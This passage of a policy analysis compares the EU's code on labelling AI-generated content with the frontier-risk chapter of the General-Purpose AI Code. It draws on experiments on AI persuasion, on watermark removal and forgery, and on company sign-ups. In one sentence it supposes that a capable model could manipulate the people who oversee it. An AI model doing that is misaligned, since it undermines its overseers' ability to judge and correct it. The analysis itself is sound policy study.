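Labels help least against persuasive arguments, because an argument can persuade people regardless of who wrote it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each participant read an AI-written message in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert did, and gave the rest no author.

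Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Almost everyone who saw the AI label believed it, yet the label changed the message's effect by only +0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval: −1.73 to +1.96). The data are therefore consistent with the label reducing the average effect by up to about 18%, but not by much more.

Two features of the study's design may have made the label seem less effective than it would be elsewhere. The label described the model as an "expert", which the EU icon does not, and some people may have found that reassuring. Also, 31% of the group without a label already thought an AI had written the message, which reduced the contrast between the two groups.

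Earlier evidence on AI-written text is mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when the label named an AI rather than a human. However, arguments that people judge unpersuasive may still influence them. In another experiment in the survey, people thought less of an adviser once they learned it was an AI, but their intention to use its advice didn't change. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a similar pattern. An article on universal basic income seemed less accurate to people when it carried a note that ChatGPT had written it, but the note had limited effects beyond that.

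A chatbot can be more persuasive than a single message because it can answer a person's objections one by one. Article 50(1) of the AI Act, which the Code does not cover, requires disclosure that a chatbot is a machine. This adds little protection because most people who open a chatbot already know what it is. They do not learn from the notice whether someone has instructed the chatbot to change their mind, who is paying for it, or whether its facts are right. Those details would give them more reason for caution than the word "AI". The EU deals with large-scale manipulation by the most capable models in its separate code on frontier risks.

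Even if labels did make AI arguments less persuasive, that would not always be good. Gallegos and colleagues mention research in which AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. A label that weakened every AI argument equally would weaken accurate corrections along with propaganda.

### The case for labels that do not change minds

Supporters can reply that a label works if people understand where the content came from, even if the content still persuades them. When the European Commission published the Code, its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that Europeans "have a right to know" whether AI has made or altered what they see, hear or read. Gallegos and colleagues also note that labels may help people decide what to read and may limit the spread of AI material, though their experiment measured neither effect.

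Labels may also make enforcement easier. According to Bontcheva and colleagues, one of the Code's stated aims is to let authorities assess providers' compliance consistently across the EU. A regulator can establish that a company failed to mark or label its content without having to prove that anyone was deceived or that a vote changed. This helps mostly against companies that regulators can identify. However, Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which engagement fell for labelled posts, which may give creators a commercial reason to leave the label off.

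The Code may not even inform people well. AlgoSoc argues that a generic "AI-generated" label can mislead people about how the content was made, and recommends labels that distinguish degrees of AI involvement and give relevant context. It adds that if labels are meant to give people a choice, people also need controls that let them act on the labels. A setting that hides AI-generated videos, for example, would work even for people whose opinions a label does not change.

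## How do AI safety organisations rank this Code against the one on frontier risks?

AI safety organisations do not seem to have ranked the two codes in public. Some leading safety researchers have supported marking AI content since at least 2023, but treat it as a limited tool. The EU's rules for severe risks from the most capable models are much heavier than its labelling rules, and are set out in the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the GPAI Code) of July 2025.

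### What each code regulates

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the drafting of the chapter on frontier risks in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that come from the most advanced capabilities and can spread widely through the EU market. Under the AI Act, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

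The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the chapter's text with a statement from its chairs and vice-chairs. They wrote the chapter assuming its duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years unless the Commission updated it.

| | Labelling Code | GPAI Code, Safety and Security chapter |
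|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 50(2), (4) and (5) of the AI Act | The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Who has the duties | Providers of generative AI systems and professional deployers | Developers of the most advanced models |
| What it regulates | Individual outputs | The model, from development until retirement |
| Main duties | Mark content, offer a detector, label deep fakes and some text | Assess and reduce severe risks, report to the AI Office, hold back a model if the risk is unacceptable |
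| Main supervisor | National market surveillance authorities | The Commission's AI Office |

Like the Labelling Code, the GPAI Code is voluntary, but the duties behind it are binding. The biggest difference is that a company following the GPAI Code may release a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. It sets its own criteria for that judgement, but must justify them to the AI Office. A company can comply fully with the Labelling Code while releasing an extremely persuasive model, as long as it marks the output.

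### Persuasion as a risk of the model

According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the GPAI Code names four risks that signatories must always assess. Three are loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The fourth is harmful manipulation, which the Code defines as strategically distorting behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. The definition specifically mentions long conversations and people who cannot reasonably detect the influence.

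A signatory must assess manipulation through the same process as a biological threat. It first writes scenarios, such as a campaign that uses the model to talk thousands of people out of voting. It then tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compares the result with risk tiers it has defined. The tiers must describe measurable capabilities, and there must be at least one tier the model has not reached. The signatory also adds a safety margin in case its tests missed some of the model's capabilities.

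If the risk is too high, the company must restrict, withdraw or withhold the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Before release, it sends the AI Office a report explaining its decision. It must also give independent evaluators free access to the released model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed.

Manipulation is hard to fit into measurable tiers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of research on general-purpose AI, describes an experiment in which people's beliefs about trivia questions shifted by 17 percentage points after they talked to an AI and by 9 after they talked to other people. A company could base a tier on that kind of gap, but trivia answers are weak evidence of how voters would respond during a campaign, when they hear from many sides. The review notes that evidence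 from real-world settings is limited and that tests may overstate or understate a model's persuasive effects.

Companies must define risk tiers for the four named risks, including manipulation, even though the science on manipulation is weak. For other risks, they may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The companies that signed the GPAI Code have met in a Commission taskforce to discuss how to identify manipulation scenarios, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

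Synthetic content is a much smaller part of the GPAI Code. The Code lists "false content" among many examples that companies draw on when they look for further risks, and watermarks and metadata among the optional methods for monitoring a model after release. The EU therefore treats persuasion by capable models mainly as a risk to assess and reduce before release, and synthetic content mainly as something to disclose. The division is not complete, because the European Commission says Article 50 also addresses "risks of deception and manipulation".

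This division makes sense for the most capable models. Gallegos and colleagues found in an experiment that a label does little against a persuasive argument, whereas a developer can train the model to refuse manipulative tasks or limit who has access to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the possibility, in connection with loss of control, that a model could manipulate the people who oversee it. A label would help even less in that case, because those people already know they are dealing with an AI.

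The Labelling Code is better suited to addressing impersonation and much ordinary fraud. Cloning a voice does not require a frontier model, so the company behind a voice-cloning tool may have no duties under the Safety and Security chapter, but it must still mark the audio.

Some manipulation can escape both codes. Suppose a group adapts a small open-weight model to run thousands of fake political supporters online. The model may be below the systemic-risk threshold, its text may carry no watermark, and the group will not label its posts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that larger models tend to be more persuasive, which is a reason to regulate them first. It also reports that, in experiments, AI systems are often at least as persuasive as non-expert humans, so a model may not need to be at the frontier to be useful in such a campaign.

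### What safety researchers have said about marking

Marking AI content has long had support among people who worry about catastrophic risk. In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. It also called for provenance and watermarking systems to distinguish real from synthetic content and to track leaked models.

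Later that year, Alistair Knott, Dino Pedreschi and colleagues, including the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, went further, arguing that a company should have to demonstrate a reliable way to detect a model's output before releasing the model to the public. The Labelling Code is weaker because it only encourages developers to build watermarks into the model itself. Under the 2023 proposal, a developer could not have released an open-weight model without a reliable detector.

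Two of these researchers later helped to write the EU's codes. University of Pisa's *EU AI Office Names Dino Pedreschi Vice-Chair of Working Group 1* announced Pedreschi's appointment to the group that drafted the providers' half of the Labelling Code. Bengio chaired one of the three working groups behind the Safety and Security chapter. These roles are evidence against the idea that labelling and frontier safety belong to rival camps, though they don't show which code either researcher considers more important.

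More recent reviews are cautious about what marks and labels can achieve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls watermarks promising, but warns that skilled actors can remove them, especially with open-weight models. It says warning labels have a modest effect, and concludes that labelling "has not proven effective" at reducing manipulation.

The review also covers harms that remain even when everyone knows the content is fake. It cites a study's estimate that 96% of deepfake videos online are pornographic. A label may stop viewers from believing such a video, but the victim is still humiliated. Child sexual abuse material is harmful whether or not it is labelled. Preventing these harms requires stopping people from making or sharing the content.

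Marks can still help safety researchers even if no viewer sees them. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that watermarks, metadata and other detectors help researchers track the spread of AI content, study its effects and identify its source when harm occurs. The GPAI Code similarly uses watermarks for monitoring. If a company's safety tests missed a manipulation campaign, marked posts could provide the first evidence of it. The update also warns that people can forge marks as well as remove them.

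Forgery matters because a false mark can discredit a genuine recording. *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) cites research in which people forged watermarks to make human work appear synthetic. It also objects to treating an AI label as a sign that content is inaccurate or deceptive. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) similarly criticises continued reliance on watermarks as "silver-bullet solutions". Both criticisms mainly concern expecting too much from marks, and neither compares the two codes.

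Direct statements from safety organisations about the Labelling Code are hard to find. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #93* reported on the first draft and the 187 written submissions that informed it, but took no position. Neither the institute nor The Future Society, another AI governance non-profit, appears to have published a submission on the Code. Rights groups contributed more visibly. WITNESS was a member of a working group and asked for stronger rules, and the Greek digital-rights group Homo Digitalis attended the opening plenary.

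This silence does not show that the organisations rank the Code low. A small organisation may think labelling worthwhile and still leave it to groups that know more about media and human rights. It may also have given its views in meetings.

### Does labelling draw effort away from larger risks?

Some people who worry about catastrophic risk may see labelling as a distraction. A deepfake law addresses a familiar problem and has results voters can see, while tests for dangerous biological knowledge are obscure and may reveal nothing for years. Politicians could therefore claim to have acted on AI without reducing its worst risks. Regulators and companies also have limited staff, so work on icons leaves less time for checking safety reports.

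The AI Office is short of staff. In their July 2025 statement, the chairs and vice-chairs of the Safety and Security chapter called for its safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the AI Act to 200. They worried that urgent deadlines left nobody responsible for following developments at the frontier. The office then helped organise the drafting of the Labelling Code, which it also has to review.

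Critics who call labelling a distraction from frontier safety overstate how much the two codes compete for staff and money. National authorities do much of the supervision under Article 50, and the people who design watermarks often don't test models for biological or cyber risks. Cancelling the Labelling Code would not automatically move its budget to frontier safety. The critics would need to show that officials or companies dropped specific safety work because of labelling, and nobody seems to have done so.

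The main argument on the other side is that a society needs reliable information to manage any serious risk, including those from AI. Seger describes epistemic security as fast becoming "a core determinant of crisis resilience". Suppose a government has to decide whether to withdraw a model after reports that it helped someone plan an attack. A fabricated recording of the developer's engineers could push ministers into the wrong decision. The developer could also delay the right decision by dismissing a genuine leaked recording as a fake.

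This is a good argument for epistemic security but a weaker one for the Labelling Code. Marks might expose the fabricated recording, but they would do little to prove that the leak was genuine. Money spent on local news or on helping officials verify evidence might protect the government's decision better. To justify prioritising labelling, supporters would have to show that it improves public knowledge more than these alternatives do for the same cost.

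Some researchers also argue for protecting society in ways that do not depend on controlling AI models. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) observes that many approaches to AI risk concentrate on identifying harmful capabilities and changing how companies develop and release models. It argues that society should also adapt to advanced AI and build resilience. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the "most neglected component" of the defences against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that work even when someone has a dangerous model.

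Marking only partly fits this approach. A bank that checks a suspicious recording for a mark is more resilient than one that does not. But the mark depends on the developer's cooperation, and it is missing when a hostile user controls the model, which is the case that worries Kapoor and colleagues most. The founding principles of their new research organisation do not mention provenance, so their call for resilience is not an endorsement of the Labelling Code.

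### What companies' choices suggest about cost

Meta refused to sign the GPAI Code in July 2025 but signed the Labelling Code a year later. When Meta refused, its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Hello Partner, *Meta Refuses to Sign EU AI Code of Practice in Shocking Statement*). Meta objected to legal uncertainties in the GPAI Code and to measures it thought went beyond the AI Act (PPC Land, 2026).

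The simplest explanation is that the Labelling Code costs Meta less. Reinisch (2026) says in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* that Meta has been working on identifying and labelling AI content since February 2024. Meta had therefore already begun much of what the Code requires. The GPAI Code could require Meta to delay or restrict a model, which might cost far more than adding a watermark.

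Meta's choice is only rough evidence of how burdensome frontier safety commitments are. The GPAI Code also covers documentation and copyright, and Meta may have objected to those parts as much as to the safety chapter. Its legal and political position may also have changed during the year. Even if the Labelling Code is easy for Meta to comply with, that doesn't show how much harm it prevents, and an easy measure with a small benefit can still be worth having.

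Google signed both codes but complained about the one on labelling. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, warns that more regulatory complexity could hurt Europe's competitiveness while the technology is still developing, and that overlapping labels could confuse people. Reinisch makes almost the same complaint for Meta. Both companies have an interest in lighter rules, but participants in the first drafting workshops also worried about too many labels and raised "information fatigue", according to the European Commission's *First working groups convened to advance Code of Practice* (2025).

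That worry applies much more to visible labels than to machine-readable marks, which most people never see. Google may even benefit from the marking rules. Massin says Google is working with Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI to spread watermarking tools based on its SynthID technology, and the Code's deadline for connecting detectors gives other companies a reason to adopt a common system.

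Apple, Amazon and xAI were not on the European Commission's list of signatories on 18 November 2026. They may still mark their content. Apple, for example, is one of Google's watermarking partners.
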